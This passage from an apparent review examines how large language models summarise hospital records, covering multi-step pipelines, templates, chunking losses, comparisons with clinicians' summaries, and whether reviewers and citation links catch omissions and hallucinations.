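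An older method checked for omissions directly. In *Self-Verification Improves Few-Shot Clinical Information Extraction*, Gero, Singh and colleagues (2023) had models extract lists of medicines, diagnosis codes or trial treatments, a simpler task than writing a summary. They then prompted the model again to find missing items. For long texts, they repeated this step five times and then continued until the model found nothing new. In another call, the model found a supporting quotation for each item, and in a last call it removed items that their quotations did not support.

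Across tasks and models, the full procedure raised F1 by an average of 0.056 over a plain prompt. For medicine names in short snippets, the omission step raised GPT-3.5's recall from 0.928 to 0.946 but lowered its precision from 0.929 to 0.881. Removing unsupported items then lowered recall back to 0.928, so the full procedure found no more medicines than the plain prompt but listed fewer wrong ones. It helped more with diagnosis codes in discharge notes of about 1,400 words, where it raised GPT-4's recall from 0.448 to 0.498 without lowering precision.

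Repeating the search works for extraction because every diagnosis belongs on a list of diagnoses. Most of the facts missing from a summary of a hospital record are rightly left out, so a model told to keep looking for more could continue until the summary was as long as the notes.

### Rules for where to look

The largest gain in expert ratings over a single prompt comes from a system based on how physicians wrote past discharge summaries. In *LCDS*, Yuan, Rui and colleagues (2025) took 500 records from 15 hospital departments and traced each part of the physicians' summaries to its likely source. They then compiled a table of the record fields that usually supply the diagnosis, the course of treatment or the medication advice in each department. If chemotherapy details came from one field in two-thirds of cases and from another in the rest, the table gives those fields priorities of 2/3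 and 1/3.

For a new patient, the software takes the text from the field with the highest priority and uses the next only if that field is missing. Rules written with medical experts then determine whether the model copies the text, summarises it, judges it against a clinical standard, draws an inference or adds advice from medical knowledge. Finally, GPT-4o links each sentence of the draft to its source so that a clinician can check and correct it.

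Medical experts reviewed GPT-4o's summaries of 150 records, ten from each department, and gave them an average score of 31.4 out of 100 with a single prompt and 52.6 with LCDS. ROUGE-L rose from 24.0 to 40.2. The single prompt told the model to reason step by step before answering, so it was more elaborate than a plain request for a summary.

Part of this gain probably comes from knowing the house style. The table and rules reflect what these physicians usually write, similar wording raises ROUGE-L scores, and standardisation was one of the experts' four criteria. A direct prompt containing the same rules might have produced some of the same gain, but Yuan and colleagues did not test one. Replacing GPT-4o with a small model fine-tuned for the task raised the experts' average score to 79.5, a larger increase than LCDS itself had brought. The paper does not give separate counts of omissions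 or hallucinations.

The source table can also repeat the warfarin error. Suppose medication advice usually comes from the latest medication list, which in the invented record is the one copied into the day 5 note. The software would not check the day 4 decision, because it uses another source only when a field is missing, not when it is out of date. LCDS also adds advice from medical knowledge. This advice may be sound, but it isn't in the record, and a reader could mistake it for the team's decision.

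### Templates and facts without a field

A template specifies what information a summary should cover before the model is given any notes. Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) built one for patients with heart failure at Mass General Brigham, a health system in New England, and describe it in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*. The template's 20 items include the type of heart failure, previous heart procedures, diuretic doses and the cardiologist's name.

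The input is the patient's latest discharge summary, admission note, clinic note and heart scan report from before the current admission. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o extracts information on the 20 items from each note, and software groups the extracts by item, keeping each note's type and date. Another call writes the summary under the template's headings, points out conflicts between notes and cites the sources.

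This grouping suits conflicts like the one over warfarin. A heading for blood thinners would put the day 4 decision and the day 5 list side by side with their dates, so the model would only have to detect the conflict. But in practice, physicians rated only 62.1% of the summaries as effective at flagging ambiguous or inconsistent information.

A template also guarantees that the summary addresses every field. If the model finds nothing for a field, it enters "NA", so a reader can see a gap that they would not notice in a paragraph. The entries can still be wrong. One physician found "NA" under type of heart failure for a patient who had heart failure, and from then on mostly used the record instead. Another found a summary that was "completely wrong".

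Verma and colleagues compared their system with ordinary chart review, but not with a direct prompt. Eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients, half of them with the summary available. With the summary, they took 9.5 minutes and answered 86.7% of questions correctly, compared with 10.3 minutes and 88.1% without it. Neither difference was significant. When they had a summary, the physicians relied on it alone for 69.5% of questions, but for only 27.6% of those about reasons not to give ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart medicine. To answer "none" to those questions from the summary alone, a physician has to trust that an empty field means the record contains no such reason.

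If the template has no field for a fact, the summary omits it without even an "NA" to show that it is missing. The heart failure template's only imaging field is for heart scans, so it would have no place for the lung nodule even if the CT report were among the four notes. The gut bleed has no field either, and one physician remarked that "bleeding issues" could matter more in real life. The developers could add a field for incidental findings, but only if they thought of it beforehand. A field for anything else important would catch more, but it would bring back the open-ended question that the template was supposed to remove.

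The London hospital group uses broader fields. Carenzo and colleagues had a November 2023 version of GPT-4 write two sections of the discharge summary, "clinical summary" and "plan and requested actions", following national guidelines on their content. The repeat scan would fit in the plan, although nothing forces the model to put it there. The system divides the summary into sections but, apart from removing repetition in very long records, does the work in a single call, with a structured prompt and four worked examples.

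Junior doctors would have signed three of nine test summaries as they stood and five after minor changes, and they refused one. They judged the clinical summary complete in eight cases and the plan complete in seven. With so few cases, the true refusal rate could lie between 2% and 43%. In three of the nine, the notes lacked information that no prompt can supply, and the doctor would have had to ask the treating team for it.

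Carenzo and colleagues did not compare the template with a plain prompt. During development, refusals fell from 47% to 18% after they revised the prompt and removed less useful notes. But they also added the answer option "yes, with minor changes" in the second round, and the share of plain "yes" answers rose only from 53% to 54%.

### Planning the content first

A fixed template suits one disease or one type of document. Earlier researchers tried to make a new plan for each patient. *SPEER* (Adams, Zucker and Elhadad, 2024) used software to find every problem, test and treatment in the notes of a hospital stay and to group different names for the same thing. The average stay had 1,666 mentions in 473 groups, and only about 27 of the groups (5.7%) appeared in the hospital course the clinician wrote.

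A small model learned to pick out those groups, and software marked them in the notes. Before writing each sentence, the language model listed the marked terms it was about to use, which helped it keep track of what it had already covered. Adams and colleagues fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on about 167,000 admissions to Columbia University's hospital. On three test sets, the models that planned covered more of the important terms and were more faithful to the notes than fine-tuned models that had no plan or received the terms as a list. Adams and colleagues did not compare SPEER with a direct prompt to a model without this training.

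The plan covers one sentence at a time. According to *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024), the thesis that includes this work, clinicians follow no consistent order when they write hospital-course summaries. Some organise them by date and others by problem, and a model trained to learn a plan from these summaries never converged.

SPEER could miss the nodule at the selection stage. The small model receives information on how often the notes mention each term, on the assumption that frequent terms tend to matter. The notes mention the nodule only once. Even if the plan included "lung nodule" and "CT", it would omit the three-month deadline, because the plan covers only problems, tests and treatments.

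### Merging chunks, and how losses compound

The oldest reason to split the task is that some records don't fit into one call. In chunking, software divides the notes, a model shortens each part, and another call merges the results. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the hospital courses for the VeriFact study this way. The London system only removes repetition from its chunks, which is safer because the wording stays the same. Carenzo and colleagues found no link between length of stay and the doctors' ratings, but they had only 48 ratings.

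The model can miss a change when the values before and after it fall in different chunks. If the creatinine of 1.0 from day 1 is in one chunk and the 2.1 from day 3 is in the next, neither chunk contains the rise. A normal result looks unimportant by itself, so the model may well drop the 1.0 when it summarises the first chunk. The merging call then receives only the 2.1, and the final summary can present the kidney injury as a reason for admission, which is the error in the invented summary.

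Losses also compound from step to step. Suppose a model extracts 95% of the important facts and a second call keeps 95% of those when it writes the summary. The summary then contains 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of the important facts. If the record has 40 such facts, about two are missing after extraction and about four are missing from the summary. A direct prompt that kept 92% would do better, even though each step on its own keeps a larger share. Five such steps would leave about 77%.

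The multiplication assumes that the steps fail independently. If both tend to drop the same kind of fact, such as a finding that only one note mentions, the total loss may be nearer 5%, but the lost facts will be of that kind every time. Losses don't compound in this way across steps that run in parallel. DistillNote runs each of its four topic prompts on the original note, so a fact passes through only two calls, one for its topic and one for the merge. A checking step can restore lost facts only if its input includes the record.

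### Cost, delay and doing it in one call

Splitting costs more mainly because it sends the same text to the model several times. DistillNote's topic prompts send the whole note four times. This hardly matters for a 412-word note, but for a hospital stay with 100,000 tokens of notes it means paying for 400,000, unless the provider charges less for repeated text. Self-verification needs at least eight calls for a long document, and Gero and colleagues name this cost as a limitation.

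How long the smaller tasks take depends partly on whether they can run at the same time. Topic prompts can, but each round of revision has to wait for the previous one. The London system's account was limited to 80,000 tokens a minute, so removing repetition from a record of more than 128,000 tokens would run into a second minute before the summary began. Some systems save time by processing less of the record. *Dual-stage and Lightweight Patient Chart Summarization for Emergency Physicians* (2025) describes a system that runs on two small offline computers and takes under 30 seconds. One computer finds the five sections of the record closest to the patient's complaint, and the other writes a short summary and a list of three critical findings. The list is meant to contain what a doctor must know whatever the complaint, but the model receives only the sections that match the complaint.

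A single call may be able to follow the same steps as a series of calls. In 2023, Gero and colleagues put all their instructions into one large prompt, which did slightly worse than their plain prompt. Fox and colleagues had more success in 2026 with checking consultation notes for omissions. Their multi-call system, which lists the facts and then checks each one, flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single call that followed the same procedure, using a prompt refined by optimisation software, flagged 36.9% and 6.2% respectively. It cost about a tenth as much per note, or a third as much if several notes shared the same list of facts. Both methods missed most of the notes with omissions, and the two studies' tasks differ too much to show whether newer models explain the improvement since 2023.

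Another option is to organise the notes instead of changing the prompt. Rauf and Papay (2026), in *Medical Summarization in Practice*, describe a system at a German hospital that runs Mistral Small 3.2 on the hospital's own computers. Software divides each patient's stay into periods and groups the entries in each period by type, such as laboratory results, medicines and notes. The model then receives everything in a single call. Three clinicians rated summaries for 31 patients on a scale of 1 to 5. The summaries averaged 2.61 when the input was plain running text and 3.02 when it was JSON, a format that labels and nests each entry. For long stays, JSON raised the average from 2.15 to 3.21 and the rating for completeness from 2.08 to 3.01. For short stays, only the rating for medical precision improved significantly, from 2.91 to 2.98.

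The sample is small, and Rauf works for the company that developed the system. But the improvement on long stays, where omissions are most common, required no extra calls to the model. Developers who test a multi-step system against a direct prompt should therefore give both the same well-organised input, or they may credit the steps with a gain that came from the formatting.

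## How model summaries compare with clinicians' own

If a hospital doesn't use a model, a clinician has to summarise the same long record, often in a hurry. The omissions and false statements described so far are a reason to avoid models only if clinicians make fewer of them. In several studies, reviewers compared the two kinds of summary, usually without knowing which was which, and the results were mixed.

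### Errors in clinicians' own notes

In an early version of their paper, Asgari and colleagues cite research estimating that the average human-written clinical note has at least one error and four omissions. The GPT-4 notes in their own experiments averaged 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions. By these figures, GPT-4 left out about as much as clinicians do and made fewer false statements. The comparison is rough because different reviewers did the two counts and "error" may cover more than hallucination. The cited research also tested BART, a much older language model, which averaged 3.9 errors and 6.6 omissions per note.

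Those figures are for notes on single consultations. A discharge summary draws on far more material, so a clinician writing one has more chances to miss something.

### Two comparisons that favour the model

The largest comparison of discharge summaries comes from five London hospitals, in *Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries* (Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues, 2026). It used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, with a prompt that clinicians had helped to design.

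Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a study of 1,294 real hospital stays. Twelve doctors who regularly write discharge summaries reviewed the clinician's original summary for about half of the stays and the model's for the rest, without knowing who had written each one. Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, adds that the admissions were between September 2022 and September 2023, and that the doctors judged the summaries against the full record and also scored the potential harm from missing or incorrect information.

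| Measure | GPT-4o mini | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries rated | 645 | 649 |
| Approved with minor changes at most | 92% | 70% |
| Clinical summary scored 3 or more for potential harm | 26.2% | 45.1% |
| Plan and requested actions scored 3 or more for potential harm | 26.8% | 51.5% |

The model's summaries also scored higher for accuracy, completeness, clarity and tone. The two groups contained different patients, but with about 650 in each, a difference in how ill they were is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

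Neither account defines how much harm a score of 3 represents, so the percentages are better for comparing the groups than for estimating how many summaries were dangerous. They do show that approval is a weak test of safety. If 92% of the model's summaries needed minor changes at most and 26.2% scored 3 or more for harm, at least 18% must have met both conditions. The doctors may have thought that a small edit would remove the danger, but that would only work if the person editing knew what to change.

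Researchers at Stony Brook University in New York chose longer hospital stays than those in London, where the median was only three days. Spangler (2026) describes their results in *Study*, an article for the newspaper Newsday. Physicians compared summaries by GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, with doctors' summaries of the same 60 cases, and preferred the model's 95% of the time. They found the model's summaries easier to understand, explain to patients and use for follow-up care. They also judged that the model's summaries had fewer clinically relevant omissions, but found no significant difference in how likely or serious any harm would be.

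Models leave out more of the important facts as the record grows, but long records are hard for clinicians too. Rachel Wong, one of the Stony Brook researchers, told Newsday that going through weeks or months of reports could take hours. A doctor who doesn't have that time will skip some of the notes and can miss more facts than the model does.

### Shorter and less complete summaries in a Dutch hospital

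In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for completeness. They tested Epic's tool for drafting hospital courses at a university hospital in Groningen, using patients from 16 departments who went home during one week in April 2025. The tool ran GPT-4o with the same prompt for every department and usually wrote the summary in a single call. This is close to direct prompting, although Epic keeps the exact prompt secret.

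Eight clinicians, half of them junior, reviewed 292 pairs of summaries. Each pair went to two of them, who rated it from 1 to 5 on three qualities without knowing which summary was the model's. They also said whether they would trust each summary in routine care.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness, median | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| Correctness, median | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Conciseness, median | 5.00 | 4.50 |
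| Total out of 15, median | 14.00 | 14.00 |
| Trusted by both reviewers | 85.3% | 95.5% |
| Trusted by one reviewer | 11.6% | 4.5% |
| Trusted by neither | 3.1% | 0% |
| Average length in words | 124 | 204 |

Mehri and colleagues conclude that the model's summaries were comparable to the physicians', largely because the total scores did not differ. But the total gives conciseness the same weight as completeness. A model that left the lung nodule out of the invented summary could lose a point for completeness, gain one for conciseness, and get the same total.

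The reviewers trusted the model's summaries less than the physicians'. Forty-three of the model's summaries were distrusted by at least one reviewer, compared with 13 of the physicians'. Both reviewers distrusted nine of the model's (3.1%) and none of the physicians'. If the same share applied to all 1,065 patients the hospital discharged that week, about 33 would have gone home with a summary that neither reviewer would trust. Style may explain part of the gap, since clinicians in an earlier study by the same group could usually tell which summaries a model had written.

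Twenty of the model's summaries (6.8%) scored 2 or less for completeness. Ten of these omitted part of the clinical course and nine omitted part of the management plan, the main information a discharge summary is meant to convey. Mehri and colleagues did not analyse the physicians' worst summaries in the same way.

The reviewers also worked without the patients' records, so they could notice that a summary had no plan or that only one version mentioned an operation, but not that both versions left out the same fact. Mehri and colleagues report that the reviewers identified no hallucinations, but a reader without the records cannot recognise a false statement that sounds plausible. The similar scores for correctness are therefore weak evidence that the two kinds of summary were equally accurate.

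Two American studies of hospital stays also gave mixed results. One, *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), covered 100 stays of three to six days in San Francisco. According to JUCM, a journal for urgent care clinicians, the physicians' and the model's summaries did not differ significantly in overall quality, but the model's were more concise and coherent but less comprehensive, as in Groningen.

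*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization* (2025) reports that, in New York, hospital courses written by a model built into the record system needed less editing than physicians' and were at least as complete, but contained more hallucinations. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, residents edited hospital courses for 100 general medicine admissions, and attending physicians, who are more senior, then looked for errors. The residents worked under artificial time limits, which may have affected how much they changed.

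### One-sentence summaries in emergency departments

GPT-4o outscored treating physicians in a study by Golchini and colleagues, which compared the model's one-sentence emergency summaries with the sentences physicians wrote at the top of their own notes. Twenty-one emergency physicians rated the 99 pairs from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written each summary. The model averaged 4.18 for accuracy against 3.40 for the treating physicians, 3.69 against 3.25 for completeness, and 3.88 against 3.21 for usefulness.

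The reviewers' overall preferences were closer. They chose the model's sentence in 50 cases (50.5%) and the physician's in 38 (38.4%), and rated the rest equal. Excluding ties, they preferred the model's sentence 56.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 46.4% to 66.7%). That range includes 50%, so the preferences alone do not show that the model was better.

Only one reviewer saw each case, so Golchini and colleagues could not measure how often two physicians would have agreed. Reviewers' strictness varied with a standard deviation of 0.65 to 0.80 points, which is about as large as the model's lead on accuracy and larger than its lead on completeness. The analysis adjusts for strictness, and each reviewer rated both sentences in a pair, so a strict reviewer would lower both scores. But the analysis can't correct for a reviewer who prefers a particular style of sentence.

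The bigger problem is that the reviewers judged both sentences against the same packet of old notes that the model had used. The treating physician had met the patient, and anything the physician learned at the bedside would look unsupported to a reviewer who had only the packet.

One reviewer preferred the model's version to the physician's (A), explaining, "She's not actually on oxygen which is why I don't like A." The packet could show that the patient was not on oxygen when she last left hospital, but not whether she had started using it since. Another reviewer preferred the physician's sentence because it mentioned unstable vital signs, which would have led the reviewer to see the patient sooner. If those were the vital signs at arrival, the model could not have included them.

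Golchini and colleagues excluded 12 of 111 completed reviews because the physician's sentence gave a different complaint from the one the model had received. They acknowledge that this does not remove all of the model's advantage and describe their results as likely upper bounds on its lead.

### What decides the result

Whether the model's or the doctor's summary scores better can depend entirely on what reviewers check them against. Suppose the doctor in the invented case tells the patient on day 6 to have a kidney test in a week, and records this only in the discharge summary. If reviewers check both summaries against the notes, they count the doctor's mention of the test as an error because the notes don't support it. If they treat the doctor's summary as the correct answer, they count the test as an omission by the model, even though no note mentioned it.

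*Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025) shows how the second standard puts models at a disadvantage. A medical expert reviewed three cases and gave GPT-4, prompted with one worked example, 3 out of 5 for completeness, correctness and conciseness in each case. No model reliably included everything in the human-written summaries. The paper suggests that clinicians often decide on discharge instructions and follow-up only when they write the summary, so the earlier notes don't contain this information. The expert thought that GPT-4 and Gemini had done reasonably well with the information in the notes.

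Checking summaries against the medical record puts doctors at a disadvantage. When Chung and colleagues did this with VeriFact, it could confirm fewer of the statements in doctors' hospital-course summaries than in a model's. A fair comparison would give reviewers everything the doctor knew, but much of that is never written down.

Reviewers also need the full record to count omissions. The model scored higher than clinicians for completeness in London, where reviewers had the record, but lower in Groningen, where they had only the summaries. This difference in access could plausibly explain the opposite results, because a long summary looks complete to someone who cannot check it, and the Dutch physicians wrote 80 words more than the model on average. Differences in prompts, hospitals and patients may also have contributed.

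The prompt can also limit completeness. Epic's tool wrote between 68 and 176 words for every Dutch patient, while the physicians' summaries ranged from 40 to 966. A model that stays under 180 words has to leave out more of a complicated stay, where a doctor can write more. The Dutch model also received laboratory and imaging findings only when a clinical note mentioned them, so it might never have received the nodule finding in the invented record. Golchini and colleagues, by contrast, credit their worked examples and selection of notes for a larger lead than in the San Francisco discharge study.

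What counts as a good summary depends on the type of document. A one-sentence emergency summary leaves out nearly everything, whether a clinician or a model writes it, and is mainly meant to frame the current problem. A model that reads old notes can easily supply the patient's history. A discharge summary also has to explain decisions and set out a plan. These were among the parts most often missing from the worst Dutch summaries.

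Longer input can affect both models and clinicians, but there is little evidence on whose summaries it harms more. In *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, a Swiss test of three open models, summaries of simpler cases consistently got better ratings, although the physicians rating them agreed poorly. Golchini and colleagues found no link between the length of the notes and the scores of GPT-4o's sentences, while physicians' sentences were rated slightly more complete when the notes were longer (a correlation of 0.23). However, the sets of notes they used were fairly short. The Stony Brook result suggests that a recent model can have its largest advantage on long stays, but it comes from 60 cases at one university.

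### Why an average can hide a dangerous omission

Suppose reviewers score 100 pairs of summaries for completeness. Every clinician's summary leaves out something minor and gets 4 out of 5. The model's summaries are complete in 99 cases and get 5, but one omits a lung nodule and gets 1. The model's average is 4.96 and the clinicians' is 4.00. The omission has no effect on the model's median, which would be 5 even if 49 of its summaries had left out a nodule.

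Harm scores have the same weakness when researchers average them. The errors that Williams and colleagues found had an average score of only 0.57 out of 7, although three had the potential for permanent harm or worse. Those three errors would barely affect a comparison of averages, even if the clinicians' summaries had contained none like them.

Small studies may also miss rare errors. If one summary in 100 has a dangerous omission, the chance that a sample of 60 contains none is 0.99^60, or 55%. With 292 summaries it is still 5%. Comparing two writers requires even more summaries. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 1% and 2%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 2,300 summaries of each kind. The London study had about 650. The lack of a significant difference in harm at Stony Brook therefore doesn't show that the model was as safe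 as the doctors.

Even when reviewers find a serious omission, they may disagree about it. In physicians' feedback on 100 summaries from MedAgentBrief, a multi-step system, 25 summaries had omissions, 20 had inaccuracies and 2 had hallucinations (Stanford University, 2026). In separate ratings of unedited summaries, physicians saw no potential for harm in 88, mild potential in 21 and moderate potential in one.

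One summary said that the patient had stopped intravenous antibiotics and started oral ones. It left out that the patient had already completed nine days of treatment, and that the oral antibiotics were to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A family doctor could have concluded that the infection still needed treatment. The physician who rated the summary saw a risk of moderate harm, but independent reviewers decided that it posed none. Because this was the only such case among 110, the rate of moderate harm is either about 1% or zero, depending on whose judgment is used.

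## Whether clinicians catch the errors that remain

Hospitals rely on clinicians to check summaries before using or signing them. Kahl and colleagues write that, with current technology, the physician is responsible for verifying what Epic's tool produces. In one of their cases, the tool described a patient's moderate aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, as "severe", which could lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. A doctor who doubts the word "severe" can check it against a single heart scan report.

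An omission leaves no statement in the summary to check, so to find it a doctor would have to read the record that the summary was meant to replace. At 240 words a minute, reading a Penn record takes a median of 18 minutes and a mean of 70 minutes.

The evidence is mixed on whether clinicians catch hallucinations more easily than omissions, as one would expect them to. In the CARE study, clinicians who had the source and were looking for missing content found only 50.4% of omissions unaided, compared with 79.0% with the software's flags. But Fox and colleagues cite a study with planted errors in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of both omissions and factual errors. Fox and colleagues suggest that omissions are especially hard for LLM judges, not for reviewers in general.

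PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* probably describes the same study. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and the researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed the errors in the four flawed drafts. A reply to a patient is short, and a doctor often knows from training what it should include, such as advice to seek urgent care, but can't know from training that a particular patient once had a nodule on a scan. Four flawed drafts are also too few for a firm comparison between two kinds of error. Still, the low rates show that doctors may miss a false statement even when they could look it up.

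### Errors in emergency discharge summaries

In a trial at a children's emergency department, whether clinicians caught a false statement depended heavily on what kind it was. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports the trial's results, citing a medRxiv preprint. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children who were going home to two groups. Staff assembled discharge documents from standard templates for one group and used drafts by an open-weight model running on the hospital's own computers for the other. The analysis covered 117 children, 59 with conventional documents and 58 with model drafts. Yesil does not name the model or give the length of its input.

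Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts before signing them. They dealt with two kinds of error very differently:

| Error in the model's drafts | Errors | Caught by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported additions | 22 | 18 (82%) |
| Abbreviations expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 (27%) |

The samples are small, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the errors were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 61% to 93% for the additions and 13% to 48% for the abbreviations.

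Added claims and wrongly expanded abbreviations are both hallucinations in the sense used here, and a doctor could have checked either against the notes. But they probably look different to a doctor who has just examined the child. An added claim is unfamiliar, while a wrong expansion replaces something the doctor did write. For example, "NAD" can mean "no acute distress" or "no abnormality detected". If a model picks the second meaning when the doctor intended the first, a remark about how the child looked becomes a report of a normal examination. The sentence still reads as it should, so the doctor has no reason to check it.

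The doctors changed most of the drafts but still missed sixteen wrong expansions, so a high rate of editing doesn't prove careful checking. Yesil recommends that hospitals compare the model's unedited drafts with the signed documents to see which errors remain.

The errors that remained seem to have done little harm. Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records for physicians as serious, and families understood the two kinds of document equally well. But only 58 cases were model-drafted, so the true rate of serious discrepancies in such cases could still be about 5%. The trial took place at one hospital and did not follow the children's health afterwards.

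Yesil reports no figures for omissions. These doctors were unusually well placed to notice them because each document covered a visit that had just taken place. A doctor who remembers ordering an X-ray can notice if the draft leaves it out.

Editing may not make a summary more complete. In a study at a large South Korean hospital, reported by JUCM, six emergency physicians wrote notes for 50 cases by hand and with a fine-tuned LLM assistant. On a five-point scale, completeness averaged 4.03 for the notes written by hand, 4.34 for the assistant's unedited drafts and 4.23 for those drafts after the physicians edited them. If the physicians had often found and restored missing facts, the score should have risen. They may have lowered it by deleting details they considered unnecessary, which would be no loss.

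### How click-to-inspect links work

A doctor reading a summary of an unfamiliar patient's record cannot check it from memory. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026) point out in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* that such a summary is often a clinician's first contact with the patient's history. Many tools therefore cite their sources, but if a citation is to a whole document, the reader must still search a note that may run to several pages.

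Their interface links each summary sentence to one sentence in the notes. When the reader clicks a summary sentence, the interface opens the source note beside the summary, scrolls to the linked sentence and highlights it.

To create the links, the software keeps a record of which note each summary sentence came from. It splits that note into sentences and, as in dense retrieval, turns each one into a list of numbers, along with the summary sentence. It then calculates the cosine similarity between the summary sentence's list, a, and each source sentence's list, b:

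similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom adjusts for their lengths. Two lists that point in the same direction score 1. The software links each summary sentence to the source sentence with the highest score, and marks the summary sentence as verified if that score is at least 0.70. Parambath and colleagues chose this threshold through clinical review within the team, not formal validation.

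Forty-six medical students, residents and senior doctors tried the interface in half-hour video sessions between November 2023 and January 2024. They used two synthetic charts, one for an ankle injury and one covering several years of clinic visits. They gave the interface an average score of 86.25 out of 100 (95% confidence interval 83.96 to 88.54) on the System Usability Scale, a ten-question survey. Participants said one click took less effort than searching a cited document, and they liked being able to check only the statements that mattered or surprised them.

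These results show that clinicians found the links easy to use. The sessions did not test whether the links helped anyone catch an error, and they included no second interface for comparison. Participants volunteered in response to emails, and Hartman works for Abstractive Health, a New York company.

Readers who check only surprising statements would also miss wrongly expanded abbreviations, because these look ordinary. If one sentence in a 36-sentence summary were wrong, a reader who checked five at random would have a 14% chance of including it. Checking the five most suspicious sentences instead would improve the chance of catching an obvious invention, but perhaps not an error that looks normal.

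### What a link can and cannot reveal

A high similarity score doesn't mean that the source supports the summary. If the summary contained "severe aortic stenosis" and the source contained "moderate aortic stenosis", the two would probably score well above 0.70 because they differ by only one word. A reader who clicked the link could catch the error, because the highlighted sentence would contain the word "moderate", but a reader who trusted the software's category would miss it.

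Suppose similar software added links to the invented summary:

| Claim in the summary | Source the link would probably open | What the reader would see |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin continues. | Medication list, day 5 | Apparent support from an outdated copy |
| Creatinine was 2.1 mg/dL. | Progress note, day 3 | The correct value, dated after admission |
| CT showed the infection. | Radiology report, day 1 | Support for the claim, with the nodule nearby |

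The first link would make the error look more credible. The second could help an attentive reader notice that the high creatinine came two days after admission, but one link can't show a change between two dates, and the normal result that settles the question is in another note.

The third link could reveal the omission by accident, because the report describes the nodule close to the infection. But the reader would need a reason to click on a sentence that looks complete, and would have to read past the highlighted text. If the nodule were in a report that the summary never cited, no link would lead to it. Links start only from sentences in the summary, so readers can use them to check what it includes but not to confirm that it is complete.

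### The randomised trial of Scout

Duke's Scout also links its claims to their sources. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues tested whether it helped clinical staff with realistic tasks. The test ran between September and December 2025 and had 20 participants from seven specialties: ten doctors, three physician assistants or nurse practitioners, and seven nurses or other specialised staff.

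A senior physician in each specialty designed a task, such as filling in a form for a meeting about a cancer patient, and chose ten familiar patient charts. Each participant completed five cases with Scout and five with the ordinary record alone, in random order. When using Scout, they also had to verify their work through its citations or in the record. The physician who set the task scored the finished forms from 0 to 10 without knowing who had completed each one or whether that person had used Scout.

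The average time fell from 9.67 minutes to 6.03, a reduction of 37.6% (95% confidence interval 31.1% to 43.5%). These times include writing the prompt and waiting for the answer. Participants also reported less mental effort.

The trial tested whether quality with Scout was noninferior, meaning not worse by more than a preset margin of half a point. To show this, the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference had to lie above −0.5.

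| Quality of the finished work | Difference with Scout | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +0.84 | 0.44 to 1.24 |
| Accuracy | +0.20 | −0.20 to 0.61 |
| Relevance | +0.05 | −0.33 to 0.43 |

All three measures met the standard, and completeness was higher with Scout. Gao and colleagues had not planned to test for superiority, but the interval for completeness is far enough from zero that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The scorers also knew the charts, so they were more likely to notice missing facts than the Groningen reviewers who saw only the summaries.

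The trial therefore provides good evidence that clinicians who use Scout and check its answers can work faster without producing worse results. It doesn't show how good Scout's answers were before the participants checked them, or how many of its errors they caught, because the scores were for the finished forms.

The study also provides little evidence about direct prompting, because no participant used a model that was given only the notes and one instruction. Scout plans its search and can return to the record for more information. The tasks also helped the clinicians and the software, because a form, unlike an open request for a summary, specifies what to look for.

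The trial was small, with two to six participants and one scorer in each specialty. Gao and colleagues call for a closer analysis of omissions, which a completeness score can't provide.

Participants rated their own performance 4.8 points lower (out of 100) with Scout, although the scorers found no loss of quality. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel surer of information they have found themselves. Some doubt may be useful if it leads clinicians to check more, but the trial didn't test whether it does.

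### Flags on claims that were correct

Gao and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 check Scout's own outputs for 70 cases, using a version of VeriFact. GPT-4.1 flagged 27 claims as unsupported by the chart and 24 as contradicting it. Forty-seven outputs had no flags.

They then checked every claim in five of the outputs by hand. The judge had approved 170 of the 187 claims, and all 170 were correct. It had flagged the other 17, but 11 of those were supported by the chart. In some cases it had overlooked evidence that Scout cited correctly, and in others it had treated a fair paraphrase as an error.

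Of the six remaining claims, two were true but lacked a proper citation. The other four were factual errors, which made up 2.1% of the claims, compared with the 9.1% suggested by the judge's flags. If the same share of flags were wrong in all 70 outputs, a manual check would confirm only 18 of the 51 flags, although five outputs are too few for a reliable estimate.

In the manual check, every claim had at least some related content in the chart. Some errors came from outdated notes that newer ones contradicted, as with warfarin in the invented record.

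### Monitoring ChatEHR after launch

A trial tests a tool for a few months, but users later make new requests and the hospital may change the model. Shah and colleagues describe how Stanford has monitored ChatEHR since opening it to about 7,000 physicians and other practitioners in September 2025. Users first watch a training video that stresses verifying answers before basing decisions on them.

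ChatEHR puts the selected part of the record into the model's context window, so asking it for a summary is close to prompting a model directly. It splits input that is too long for one call into chunks. It also chooses the model based on input length, so the error rates below are not those of a single model.

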